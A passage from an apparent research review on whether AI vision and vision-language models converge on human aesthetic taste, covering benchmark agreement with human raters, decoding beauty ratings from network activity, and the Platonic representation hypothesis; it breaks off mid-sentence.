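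An animal may approach something for many reasons. The chick may be looking for its mother and the bat for food, and an animal in a maze may enter one branch only to get away from the noise in the other. Gaze is even harder to interpret. Mühlenbeck and colleagues rely on the principle that people and animals tend to look at whatever has their attention, but an animal may attend to something because it is frightening or unfamiliar.

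After the rhythm experiment, Haiduk and colleagues asked the human participants how beautiful they found the sounds, and the ratings largely matched the time spent listening. This supports using listening time as a measure of taste in humans, but budgerigars can't give ratings for comparison. Brain activity is a partial substitute. Le Covec and colleagues cite evidence that the songs of white-throated sparrows activate reward pathways in other sparrows' brains, much as music does in people's. This is a reason to think that the birds get something like pleasure from the songs, though food and sex activate reward pathways too.

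Mendelson defines beauty as a feeling, and thinks that other animals with senses and brains probably have it. *Aesthetic preference for artificially selected color variant affects mate choice copying behavior*, a study of a small fish, notes that biologists presume aesthetic preferences come from subjective experience, which they cannot observe. Even if Mendelson is right, other animals need not find the same things beautiful as people do. A frog might be indifferent to a string quartet but as moved by a chuck as a person is by the quartet.

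Animal choices have one clear advantage as evidence about convergence, because no frog or cricket in these experiments had learned what people like. Their slight agreement with people must therefore come from how frogs, crickets and humans perceive sound and what they want from it. Most AI models, by contrast, have learned from enormous numbers of human judgments, so their agreement could be a prediction of human opinion.

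## Model ratings compared with human ratings as models grow

Vision-language models, unlike frogs and crickets, have learned from human judgments, so they should agree with people at least a little. It is fairly easy to check whether larger models agree more, because developers already use such models in place of paid human raters and want to know how much to trust them.

### Larger and smaller models in one family

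Comparisons work best within a family of models, whose members usually have similar designs and differ mainly in size. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's family of open models. Each model received an editing instruction and two edited versions of a picture, then chose the better one. The version with 4 billion weights made the same choice as people 60.9% of the time, the 8-billion version 63.6% and the 32-billion version 67.6%. A compressed copy of the largest, which stores each weight less precisely, reached 68.0%.

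Making the model eight times larger added about seven percentage points. Some of that gain may be unrelated to beauty, since one edit can be better than another simply because it follows the instruction. Small differences may also be due to chance. For example, the compressed copy scored 3.1 points higher than the original on edits that combine several source pictures, although compression adds no ability.

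How a model is asked to judge pictures can affect its agreement with people more than its size does. On a different set of edits, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 58.3% of the time when it scored each picture separately and 83.7% when it compared two pictures directly. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with human scores in *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*. When eight experts both scored and compared images, the rankings implied by their scores matched their own comparisons poorly.

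*AesTest* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier family, on multiple-choice questions. Ten amateurs and five professional photographers also answered a sample of 100 questions. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| What the question asks for | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights | Amateurs | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picture's content, style, emotion or aesthetic score | 52% | 57% | 48% | 51% |
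| The critique that fits a picture | 58% | 61% | 40% | 44% |
| The best of several similar photographs, crops or retouching steps | 45% | 46% | 40% | 59% |
| The best framing of a scene | 30% | 30% | 35% | 83% |

The larger model did better mainly at describing pictures and matching them with words, and gained almost nothing at choosing the better picture or improving one. For the framing questions, software extended a good photograph into a panorama, and the correct answer was the photographer's original view. Both models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The professionals' 83% is a rough figure because it comes from five people and a small number of questions, but the gap is too wide for the small sample to explain.

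Size matters even less once models are trained directly on a particular taste. In *Beyond Pixels* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2025), professional interior designers rated 17,753 AI-generated pictures of rooms for layout, harmony, lighting or distortion. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on four-fifths of the pictures and tested them on the rest. Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights predicted the designers' average ratings with correlations of 0.841, 0.853 and 0.849.

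This levelling off might mean that the smallest model could already learn everything the larger ones could. It might also mean that all three were close to the noise ceiling, since at most five designers rated each picture. A larger model could still do better on ratings from a bigger panel.

Larger models don't consistently encode more information about beauty either. In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) fitted linear formulas to predict human ratings of photographs from each model's internal activity. The ratings covered eleven attributes, such as lighting and colour harmony, and an overall aesthetic score. Among the Qwen3-VL models, the 2-billion-parameter version did best on six attributes, the 4-billion version on three and the 8-billion version on two. Most of the margins were tiny, and the correlations for the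 overall score were 0.725, 0.727 and 0.720 respectively.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, by contrast, the 12-billion-parameter version beat the 4-billion-parameter version on nine of the eleven attributes, and its correlation for the overall score was 0.719 compared with 0.700. Size may therefore help in some families, but the effect is small.

### The most capable models

Feng and colleagues also tested 20 frontier models on 400 sets of pictures, each containing fine art, photographs or illustrations of similar subjects. Ten experts judged which picture in each set was best and which was worst. A set counted as correct only if the model identified both pictures in three different random orders. The strongest model got 26.5% of the sets right, compared with 68.9% for human experts. According to a summary of a blog post by Feng and colleagues, that model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer generations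 of models had improved somewhat on older ones.

The scoring is strict. The sets contain three pictures on average, and three pictures can be ranked in six ways. A judge with arbitrary but consistent preferences would name the best and worst correctly for one such set in six, or 17%. A judge that guessed at random each time would have to guess right three times in a row, which would happen on only about 0.5% of sets. A low score can therefore come from inconsistency as well as from unusual taste, and the blog summary reports that the models' answers changed with the order of the pictures. The results date from May 2026, so they leave out more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.

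Frontier models do better at broad judgments than at fine ones. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), their scores for the look of app and website interfaces agreed moderately with those of professional designers. They could often tell which of two interfaces someone had deliberately spoiled, but the best model identified the fault, including its location and the principle it broke, only 24.7% of the time.

*AesCanvas* (2026) tests whether models can tell if an image suits a given context. Newer models did better than older ones from the same family, and the best frontier model was right 91.69% of the time. Models built specifically to assess beauty scored below 30%, partly because they accepted far too many images. They had apparently learned to recognise attractive pictures but not to tell when one is out of place. General ability clearly helps, but the task depends at least as much on understanding a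 situation as on taste.

A test from human psychology gave a much worse result, though it was tried only on small models. Yao and Qiu (2025), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have Good Taste?*, gave five open models the Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test, which scores people by how often they choose the same abstract designs as a panel of artists. The models were idefics2-8b, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gemma 3n E2B, moondream2 and Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano VL 8B. Together they chose the artists' design 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. In the original 1979 research, adults averaged about 70% and children about 60%.

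The two models with 8 billion weights scored highest, at about 54%, but each gave fewer than 240 usable answers, and chance could easily produce that figure. The wording of the question also had a large effect, with one model's score ranging from 36% to 63% across five versions. The experiment shows that these small models lacked this ability, but Yao and Qiu tested no frontier model, so it doesn't show whether the ability appears in larger models.

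### Why overall rankings agree better than single judgments

*PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement. Twelve AI models each completed 100 pixel-art tasks, and ten people with professional art backgrounds ranked the twelve results for every task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored each picture from 0 to 100 without seeing the competing pictures. Averaged over all the tasks, its ranking of the twelve models correlated at 0.958 with the human ranking. The rankings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at 0.980.

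Agreement on single tasks was much lower. Hong and colleagues measured it with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of pictures:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

GPT-6 Astra's order for the twelve pictures had a τ of 0.557 with the raters' combined order, so, ignoring ties, it put about 78% of the 66 pairs in the same order. The τ between two individual raters was only 0.459, or about 73% of pairs.

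The overall rankings agree so well because averaging cancels disagreements about particular pictures. Suppose a person's score for a picture is the general skill of the model that drew it plus something specific to that picture, and the judge's score has the same form. Both detect the same general skill, but their reactions to the specifics are unrelated. If *Q* is the variance of skill between the models, *D* the variance of the specific part and *T* the number of tasks, then

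correlation between average scores = *Q* / (*Q* + *D*/*T*)

When *Q* and *D* both equal 1, the correlation is 0.5 for one task, 0.91 for ten tasks and 0.99 for a hundred. With enough tasks, a judge that often disagrees with people about which of two pictures is better can still identify the best artist almost perfectly.

Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias for or against one artist. GPT-6 Astra gave the pictures by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview an average rank of 8.1 out of twelve, while people gave them 6.8. GPT-6 Astra also ranked its own pictures first, but nine of the ten raters put those pictures first too, so favouritism is unlikely to explain that ranking.

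A judge's overall ranking can be a poor guide to its taste, as the results for the other judges show. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a τ about 0.14 lower than GPT-6 Astra's and agreed with the raters less than any individual rater did, yet its overall ranking also correlated with the human one at 0.958. Claude Opus 5 was closer to people than DeepSeek on single tasks, but its overall ranking correlated at only 0.825. Li and colleagues found a similar contrast in *GenArena*. Their judge with 8 billion weights matched human choices less than two-thirds of the time in the test of model sizes, but its ranking of seven image-editing systems correlated at 0.86 with a ranking based on public votes.

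### How closely people agree with one another

On the tasks in *PixelBench*, GPT-6 Astra agreed with a panel of ten human raters about as well as one of its members did. The raters' combined order is steadier than any one rater's, and so easier to match. To compare the model with people fairly, Hong and colleagues left out one rater at a time and compared both that rater and the model with the other nine. The raters' τ averaged 0.578 and ranged from 0.465 to 0.649. The model's was 0.554, higher than that of three raters.

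Feng and colleagues found a large gap instead, but their task was very different. Their pictures had matching subjects, and their scoring allowed no mistakes. The pixel-art pictures varied widely in quality, and the raters also judged how well each picture followed its instructions. The model was given a written list of what to look for and a reference image, which eight of the ten raters had also seen. Adding these aids, along with a small change in how the picture was presented, raised the model's τ from 0.528 to 0.557, so they explain only a little of its success.

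Agreement between people can be a low standard. In *Beauty in the Eye of AI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose their favourite of eight drawings of the same network (dots joined by lines). They collected choices for 11,531 networks and analysed the choices of 25 people. On average, two people chose the same drawing 38.34% of the time, compared with 11.5% for random choices.

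GPT-4o mini agreed with people 19.7% of the time when Zhang and colleagues showed it just the drawings. Agreement rose to 33.11% when they replaced the drawings with lists of numbers that another network, DINOv2, had computed from them, and added an example of what people like. With the same kind of input, the more capable GPT-5 reached 27.80%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.81%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.70% and Qwen3, with 235 billion weights, 11.77%. The ranking doesn't follow capability. However, interpreting hundreds of unexplained numbers is a strange way to judge a drawing, and the team had developed the method with GPT-4o mini.

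Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on tens of thousands of the human choices. Versions of DINOv2 with 21, 86 and 300 million weights then matched human choices 35.05%, 36.81% and 35.90% of the time. These differences were not statistically significant, even though the largest network was 14 times the size of the smallest.

These scores are close to the rate at which people agree with each other, but still fall short of what a model could score by matching the average person's taste. For one network, 56% of 43 people chose the same drawing out of eight, and 16% chose one other drawing. If the rest spread their choices evenly over the remaining six, two people picked at random would agree about 35% of the time, while a model that chose the most popular drawing would agree with people 56% of the time.

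Across the full set of choices, people chose the drawing made by the Kamada–Kawai method 43.4% of the time. A rule that always selected that drawing would therefore have matched their choices more often than any of the models did, and more often than people matched one another. Applying the rule requires knowing which method made each drawing, but not intelligence or aesthetic judgment.

### Similar ratings, different feelings

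Models can match people's average ratings while describing the experience of beauty quite differently. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the beauty of 347 photographs from 1 to 9. They also asked what emotions each photograph aroused and how strongly the models associated it with sensations in seven parts of the body. More than 500 people had answered comparable questions in an earlier study.

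The models' average ratings closely tracked the human averages but were about 1.3 points higher. Individual people differed more from one another than from any of the models. Like people, the models associated beauty with joy and admiration, and ugliness with disgust and anxiety.

The models' ratings of bodily sensations didn't match people's. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen when they found a photograph beautiful, and beauty had no significant relation to sensations elsewhere in the body. Most of the model conditions lacked this link, and in them higher beauty ratings went with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. Beauty was also strongly linked with awe and entrancement in the models' ratings, but the human ratings showed no significant link.

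The models have no bodies, so their answers about sensations in the abdomen can only have been guesses or repetitions of what people write. People often describe beautiful things as awe-inspiring, but they seldom write about feeling anything in the abdomen. Abe and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too little about bodily sensations, or that later training to make the models helpful and harmless may have distorted their answers. In either case, the models gave human-like ratings without the pattern of feelings that accompanies them in people, as one would expect if they had learned which photographs people call beautiful.

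### Information that the answers leave out

A model's answers can also understate what it has learned. In *Lost in Read-out*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether photographs were of good or poor quality. The main analysis covered Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion weights. On a standard set of photographs, these three models' answers correlated with human ratings at 0.64, 0.74 and 0.71. The researchers then used human ratings of 2,000 other photographs to fit linear formulas that predict ratings from the activity in each model's visual layers. On the standard set, the formulas' predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.90 to 0.92 for all three models.

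Most of the information was still present in the model's last layer and was lost when the model turned it into the words "good" or "poor". Compared with people's ratings, the models' ratings were too high for colourful photographs and too low for sharp ones. In four of the five models, the ratings were also skewed towards photographs that a separate program rated as beautiful, so they partly measured attractiveness even though the question was about technical quality.

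The researchers confirmed where the information was lost by rewriting a single unit in the last layer. This raised the smallest model's correlation from 0.64 to 0.80, above the 0.71 of the unaltered model with 9 billion weights. The change used the same 2,000 human ratings and took about two seconds to calculate. But it lowered the two larger models' scores on artificially degraded photographs.

The experiment is about the quality of photographs rather than their beauty, but Ryu and Yanaka found something similar for aesthetic ratings. Formulas fitted to a model's internal activity predicted an individual's taste much better than the model's answers in words did, even when the model was given examples of that person's ratings. If larger models agree more with people, they may be better at expressing information that smaller ones already contained.

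### Intelligence or exposure

Larger models have usually had more exposure to human taste. They can also retain more of what they have learned from, so exposure may have more effect on a larger model even when a whole family shares the same training data. Suppose agreement with people depends on general capability and on how much a model has absorbed from records of human taste:

agreement = *a* + *b* × log(capability) + *c* × log(exposure)

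If exposure grows in proportion to capability raised to the power *k*, then log(exposure) equals *k* × log(capability) plus a constant. Leaving out the constant,

agreement = *a* + (*b* + *ck*) × log(capability)

A graph of agreement against capability shows only the sum *b* + *ck*, so the line would rise even if capability by itself added nothing (*b* = 0). A rising line is therefore evidence that models are converging on knowledge of human taste, but it can't show that intelligence caused the convergence.

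Several comparisons suggest that exposure to human judgments has a large effect on how closely a model's ratings match people's. Without special training, GPT-5's ratings of rooms correlated with the designers' ratings at 0.32 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 0.41, while the 2-billion-weight model that Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned reached 0.84. GPT-5 is presumably better than that small model at almost every other intellectual task. The small model had also learned how these particular designers used their rating scale and what kinds of mistakes the image generators made, but this too is exposure to human judgments, and it made far more difference than general capability did.

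Feng and colleagues obtained a similar result with fewer examples. Fine-tuning on 2,000 expert judgments brought a model with 35 billion weights close to the accuracy of an open model with 397 billion.

Another way to hold capability fixed is to compare one model's performance on different kinds of art. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, write critiques of Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian art. Claude Opus 4.5 graded them against critiques written by experts, and 13 of the 15 models received higher marks for Western art. All the models were better at describing a work's appearance than at explaining its symbolism, history or philosophy.

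A model is equally intelligent whether it is critiquing a French painting or an Indian one, so the difference probably comes from having learned more about Western art. However, the grader may have had the same gap in its knowledge. Pairs of human experts agreed only moderately when they scored such critiques, and the marks measured cultural understanding rather than liking. The experiment is better evidence that exposure affects a model's knowledge about art than that it affects which works the model rates as beautiful.

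Greater intelligence may help a model learn more from the same exposure, and the rise in *GenArena* may be an example. But the model would still be learning what people like. Zhang and colleagues explicitly asked GPT-4o mini for the drawing that "best aligns with human preferences". Getting better at answering such a question is convergence of knowledge, which believers in the orthogonality thesis already expect.

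To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same material, then repeat the training without ratings, reviews and admiring captions. None of these studies did that. Removing human taste completely would also be difficult, because even a collection of pictures without words reflects people's choices about what to photograph and which photographs to publish.

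## Signs of beauty inside networks never taught human taste

Developers train many vision networks without ratings, reviews or captions. Some learn to sort photographs into categories such as "teapot" and "lion". Others, called self-supervised networks, learn from unlabelled photographs, for example by producing similar codes for two altered copies of the same picture. Neither task involves judging beauty, but networks trained on either one contain a good deal of information about which pictures people find beautiful.

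### Decoding ratings from a frozen network

Researchers extract this information by linear decoding. Conwell and colleagues froze each network, so that its weights could no longer change, then fed it a picture and recorded the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. They predicted the picture's average human rating with a simple formula:

predicted rating = *w*₀ + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

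Some layers are very large, so they condensed these to 5,830 numbers by a method that roughly preserves how far apart the pictures are. That is still far more than the 900 pictures in their main set. A formula with more weights than pictures can match any ratings perfectly, even random ones, so a good fit alone proves nothing. They therefore chose the weights that minimise

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ Σ *w*²

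The second term penalises large weights, which discourages formulas that fit chance features of particular pictures. The researchers also left out one picture at a time, fitted the formula to the other 899 and predicted the missing rating. After 900 rounds, they correlated the predictions with the actual ratings and scored each network by its most predictive layer. Choosing the best of many layers slightly inflates every network's score.

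### What 180 networks encode

Conwell and colleagues surveyed 180 networks. The 900 photographs showed people, animals, objects and scenes, and had ratings for beauty, pleasantness and arousal (how stirring a picture is). A second set of more than 500 pictures showed art, faces, landscapes and buildings, and had ratings for beauty only. The table pools all these ratings.

| Network | Explainable variance explained |
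|---|---|
| Average of 72 object-recognition networks | 54% |
| Best network trained on pictures alone | 73% |
| Best CLIP network, trained on pictures with captions | 87% |

For beauty alone, the average object-recognition network explained 57% in the first set and 61% in the second. The second figure is probably too high because those ratings were noisier. The correction from classical test theory lowers it to about 52%.

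In the first set, the average network's predictions of beauty were closer to the group's mean rating than 74% of individual raters' scores were. In the second, they were closer than every rater's. This comparison favors the networks, because the researchers had fitted the formula to the group's mean, while each person followed their own taste.

Training made a large difference. None of the 72 object-recognition networks predicted any of the ratings better with random weights than with trained ones. Tang and colleagues got a less clear result from the amount of activity in each layer. The correlation between predictions and human ratings also rose by an average of 0.42 from a network's first layer to its last. The edges and colours that early layers detect therefore seem to matter less than the more complex features that deeper layers build from them.

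The kind of training mattered too. Conwell and colleagues compared 24 networks of identical design that had learned different tasks, such as detecting edges or estimating depth, from the same 4.5 million indoor scenes. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes learned the most useful features. But all 24 did substantially worse than networks of the same design trained on more varied photographs, so the images a network learns from also affect how well it encodes beauty.

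The 22 self-supervised networks had an average correlation of 0.688 with human ratings, compared with 0.685 for networks trained on category labels. A network can evidently form the relevant features without labels such as "face" or "beach".

The networks predicted ratings of faces best, with an average correlation of 0.88, and ratings of art worst, at 0.45. People also agree least about art, so there was less shared taste to predict. When the researchers fitted a separate formula to each person's ratings of beauty, the correlation averaged 0.43 and ranged from −0.08 to 0.67 across individuals. People with typical taste were the easiest to predict. Unusual tastes may depend on things the networks don't encode, such as personal memories, or people with unusual ratings may be less consistent.

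CLIP's advantage is hard to interpret because it was trained on captions and also on far more pictures than most of the other networks. A fairer comparison used networks trained on the same 15 million pictures. Training with captions instead of pictures alone changed the explained share by −1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the network's size. Combining the two methods helped more. In the largest network, the combination explained 12 points more than captions alone, and CLIP explained another 12 points on top of that.

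In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) examined only beauty ratings. Their best network trained without captions, on about a billion pictures, explained 75% of the explainable variance in the ratings. They also had software write a caption for each photograph, then predicted the photograph's rating from a language model's encoding of the caption. This explained 39% to 60% of the same variance, depending on the captioning software. A short caption mostly names what a picture shows and leaves out its light and composition. Unless the captions also contained words of praise, subject matter must account for a large part of these ratings.

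### Where the preference comes from

Linear decoding applies weights fitted to human ratings to the network's features, so the preference comes from people. Reversing the sign of every weight would predict the ratings of someone with exactly the opposite taste just as accurately, without any change to the network. The same networks also explained 51% of the explainable variance in arousal and 45% in pleasantness, but that is no reason to think they seek out stirring pictures. The results are evidence that representations converge, but they don't show whether any network has a taste of its own.

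They also give little support to the idea that networks form a single concept of beauty. If they did, a formula fitted to one kind of picture should work for others. Conwell and colleagues found that formulas fitted to landscapes in one set predicted ratings of landscapes in the other with correlations of 0.45 and 0.47. But formulas fitted to faces predicted ratings of the pictures in the main set with an average correlation of only 0.06. A network seems to encode many separate features that happen to please people, and people's ratings group them as "beautiful".

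Kovalenko, Rusnak and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with buildings in *Projecting Beauty*. They trained small add-on networks to predict ratings of photographs from the features of five frozen vision networks, then applied the add-ons to three-dimensional scans of historic buildings and streets. The five sets of scores for parts of the buildings did not match one another or any other measure. Nobody had rated those parts for beauty, so the team could not check which scores, if any, were right.

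Some signs of beauty don't have to be fitted to ratings, but they are much weaker than those that do. One is the number of active units, which Tang and colleagues used as a stand-in for energy use. Dibot, Tieo and colleagues earlier reported a related link between beauty and sparse activity, in which only a few units respond strongly (*Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty*, 2023).

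### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a bolder proposal, that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality even when their designs, tasks and data differ. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like different shadows of one world, and a good enough learner would work out what casts them. The idea is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

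Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are suitable for many tasks than for one, so general systems have fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions. For an idealised world, they also show that a network trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together will learn

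similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))] + constant

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together. If beaches appear in 1% of observations, sunsets in 2% and both in 0.1%, they occur together five times as often as chance predicts, and the logarithm is about 1.6. A network that reads about beaches and sunsets would learn the same number as one that processes photographs of them, provided that neither words nor photographs lose any information about the world. In reality both do. But the equation contains no term for liking, so two networks that both learned it perfectly would still have no reason to enjoy a sunset.

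To compare real networks, Huh and colleagues find each picture's *k* nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar codes, in both networks:

agreement = (number of neighbours in common) / *k*

If a photograph of a harbour has ten nearest neighbours in each of two networks and the networks share four of them, their agreement on that photograph is 0.4. The overall score is the average over all pictures. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision networks when the researchers matched Wikipedia pictures to their captions. However, the highest score was only about 0.16, where chance would give 0.01 and the maximum is 1. The researchers leave open whether that is strong agreement.

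Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that larger networks score higher on many measures of similarity even when their codes are unrelated. They corrected for this by randomly shuffling which items belong together and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours survived. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, when relations between items are compared rather than exact distances, some larger-scale structure also survives correction and generally strengthens with capacity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes such conflicts partly to researchers applying different criteria to the same models.

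Agreement between words and pictures looks especially fragile. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with far more items to choose from. One score fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions to 0.008 on 15 million. In the small set, a photograph of a car might have another car as its nearest neighbour in both networks because nothing was closer. In the large set, the vision network might match it to a car in the same pose and the language model to a different picture of the same make. Pairs of vision networks still agreed much more closely, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. The link with capability also levelled off in recent language models when the researchers measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

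### Do networks agree more about beautiful pictures?

*Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) used the neighbour test to compare DINOv2, a self-supervised vision network, with two families of networks similar to CLIP. The photographs came from a large collection rated by an online community of photographers. The match between DINOv2 and the other networks was closer for highly rated photographs than for poorly rated or ambiguous ones. Within a single network, the codes of highly rated photographs were also more similar to one another than those of poorly rated ones, and this difference was greater in larger and better-performing networks.

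Rusnak concludes that beauty has an objective basis, which people perceive and help to shape. He argues that a network trained only on images has no access to how people use the word "beautiful". If the word referred to nothing real in the pictures, he reasons, such a network should not be able to capture their common structure.

Two criticisms of the Platonic hypothesis don't apply to his main result. He compared good and bad photographs within the same networks, so network size can't explain the difference. He also measured agreement between vision networks, the kind of agreement that persisted in Koepke and colleagues' larger sets. But there are simpler explanations for his result than objective beauty.

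Highly rated photographs may just have clearer subjects. Kovalenko and colleagues point out that communities of this kind judge photographs by exposure, framing and isolation of the subject. A sharp picture of a kingfisher against a plain background is easy to group with other pictures of kingfishers. A dim snapshot of a crowded kitchen could go with pictures of people, food or furniture, so two networks may well place it differently.

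A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose two networks divide 1,000 photographs into the same groups by subject, but order the photographs within each group at random. If each group contains *s* photographs, and *s* is larger than *k*, then

expected agreement = *k* / (*s* − 1)

With *k* = 10, ten broad groups of 100 photographs give an agreement of 0.10, and fifty narrow groups of 20 give 0.53. The networks would therefore agree about five times as much on photographs whose subjects they can identify precisely as on those they can identify only roughly, even though they share no sense of beauty in either case.

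The training photographs offer another explanation. Rusnak observes that people mostly upload pictures they consider good enough to share, so even a network trained only on images has been exposed to human taste. Such a network gets more practice with attractive photographs than with dull ones, and probably learns more reliable codes for them. Larger networks can absorb more of the same material, which would explain why the difference within a network grows with size.

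Rusnak sees this human filtering as part of how objective beauty reaches the network. He could add that people must have some reason for choosing the pictures they do, but that reason might lie in human eyes and interests, and we can't tell from a network trained on those pictures whether it lies anywhere else.

Researchers could easily test these explanations. Passport photographs and pictures in hardware catalogues have clear subjects but little beauty, so if networks agreed strongly about them too, clarity would be the likely cause. Comparing good and bad photographs of the same kingfisher would help separate beauty from subject matter. A harder but more informative test would use networks trained on footage from cameras that nobody had aimed. Until someone runs such tests, Rusnak's results show only that networks respond differently to popular and unpopular photographs. The later paper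 on buildings, which he co-wrote, is more cautious. It describes successful decoding as a matter of "statistical recoverability, not the metaphysics of beauty", and adds that agreement among models is not agreement with people.

### Preferred pictures and the words that describe them

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) found a similar effect between vision networks and language models. The researchers took 1,000 cases in which someone asked an image generator for a picture, received two and chose one. They fitted linear formulas to predict the vision network's code for a picture from the language model's code for the request, and the reverse. In every pair of models they tested, the predictions were more accurate for the pictures people chose.

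He and colleagues interpret their result as a matter of how well each picture fits the meaning of the request, so it need not mean that two kinds of network independently recognise the more beautiful picture. Someone who asks for a fox in a red scarf, for example, will usually reject a picture without the scarf, however lovely the fox. The rejected picture also corresponds less closely to the words, so the formulas should predict it less well.

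Another of their experiments supports that interpretation. Turning photographs grey or tilting them by 15 degrees did not weaken the match between pictures and captions, although either change can spoil a good photograph. Removing the main objects or the background weakened it considerably. The match depends on what a picture contains, and seems to depend little on qualities that help make it beautiful.

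### Where networks and people part ways

If capable networks were converging on a representation that people share, the best ones should increasingly classify pictures as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Such classifiers are among the more human-like networks. The researchers used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of the classifiers confidently disagree. One might label a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels.

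On pictures designed to make the four classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority opinion of other people matched those choices at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, because each person had to agree with exactly one of two opposing networks. One classifier could still have scored much higher. In a simulation where people judged exactly as one classifier did, that classifier scored over 85%, but none came close to this in the real experiment.

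Results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these classifiers played no part in creating the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Two classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, which also fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a classifier's agreement with people and its size or accuracy.

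This experiment makes the success of decoding beauty from ordinary photographs look less secure, but does not contradict it, since the pictures were strange by design and the task was to name objects. Decoding relies mostly on a network's deepest layers, which in a classifier also produce the category labels. In most of their tests, Conwell and colleagues fitted and tested their formulas on pictures from the same collection, so the formulas might fail on unusual pictures.

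Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that networks have been moving away from human vision as they improve. For years, networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted neural activity in a monkey's visual cortex more accurately. This held up to about 70% accuracy on a standard set of photographs, when the networks explained roughly half of the variation in neural activity. Beyond that, more accurate networks predicted neural activity less well.

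A second set of recordings, from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes, showed the same reversal. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects better than people do, predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small network from 2019. In the third comparison, people marked the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object in it, and the researchers compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. Agreement rose with accuracy at first, then fell steeply as the more accurate networks came to rely on background textures and even watermarks.

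This seems to conflict with Conwell and colleagues' finding that some of the more modern networks predict human feelings best, but the two results measure different things. Linear decoding can pick out any useful feature from thousands, however little the network relies on it. A network could therefore contain everything needed to predict human ratings of beauty and still base its own decisions on something people would never notice. Networks could also grow more like one another while growing less like people, since they learn from similar photographs and have no bodies or daily lives to give them human priorities.

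Linsley and colleagues reversed the drift by training networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked. The networks' decisions became more human-like, and their activity matched the monkeys' neurons better. These designs can therefore still achieve human-like vision, but developers have to train for it deliberately.

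## Comparisons of models with one another

If capable learners converge on beauty, models built by different companies should agree about it with each other as well as with people. The two kinds of agreement are easy to confuse, because any two models that track human opinion will also agree with each other to some extent. Suppose two models' ratings correlate with average human ratings at *r*₁ and *r*₂, and everything else that affects their ratings is unrelated. Then

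correlation between the models = *r*₁ × *r*₂

If two models each correlate with people at 0.6 and have nothing else in common, they should correlate with each other at 0.36. If they correlate at 0.8, they also share something that people don't, such as a bias in their training data.

### Rankings of K-pop songs and videos

*Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models agree about songs and music videos by 14 South Korean girl groups. Six audio configurations ranked 373 songs, and 28 vision-language configurations ranked 278 music videos with the sound removed. The six configurations came from three models and the 28 from 16, because many of the models can either answer at once or reason first, and each setting counts as a configuration. The models compared two songs or two videos by the same group at a time, without titles or popularity figures.

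To measure agreement within each group's work, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's *W*:

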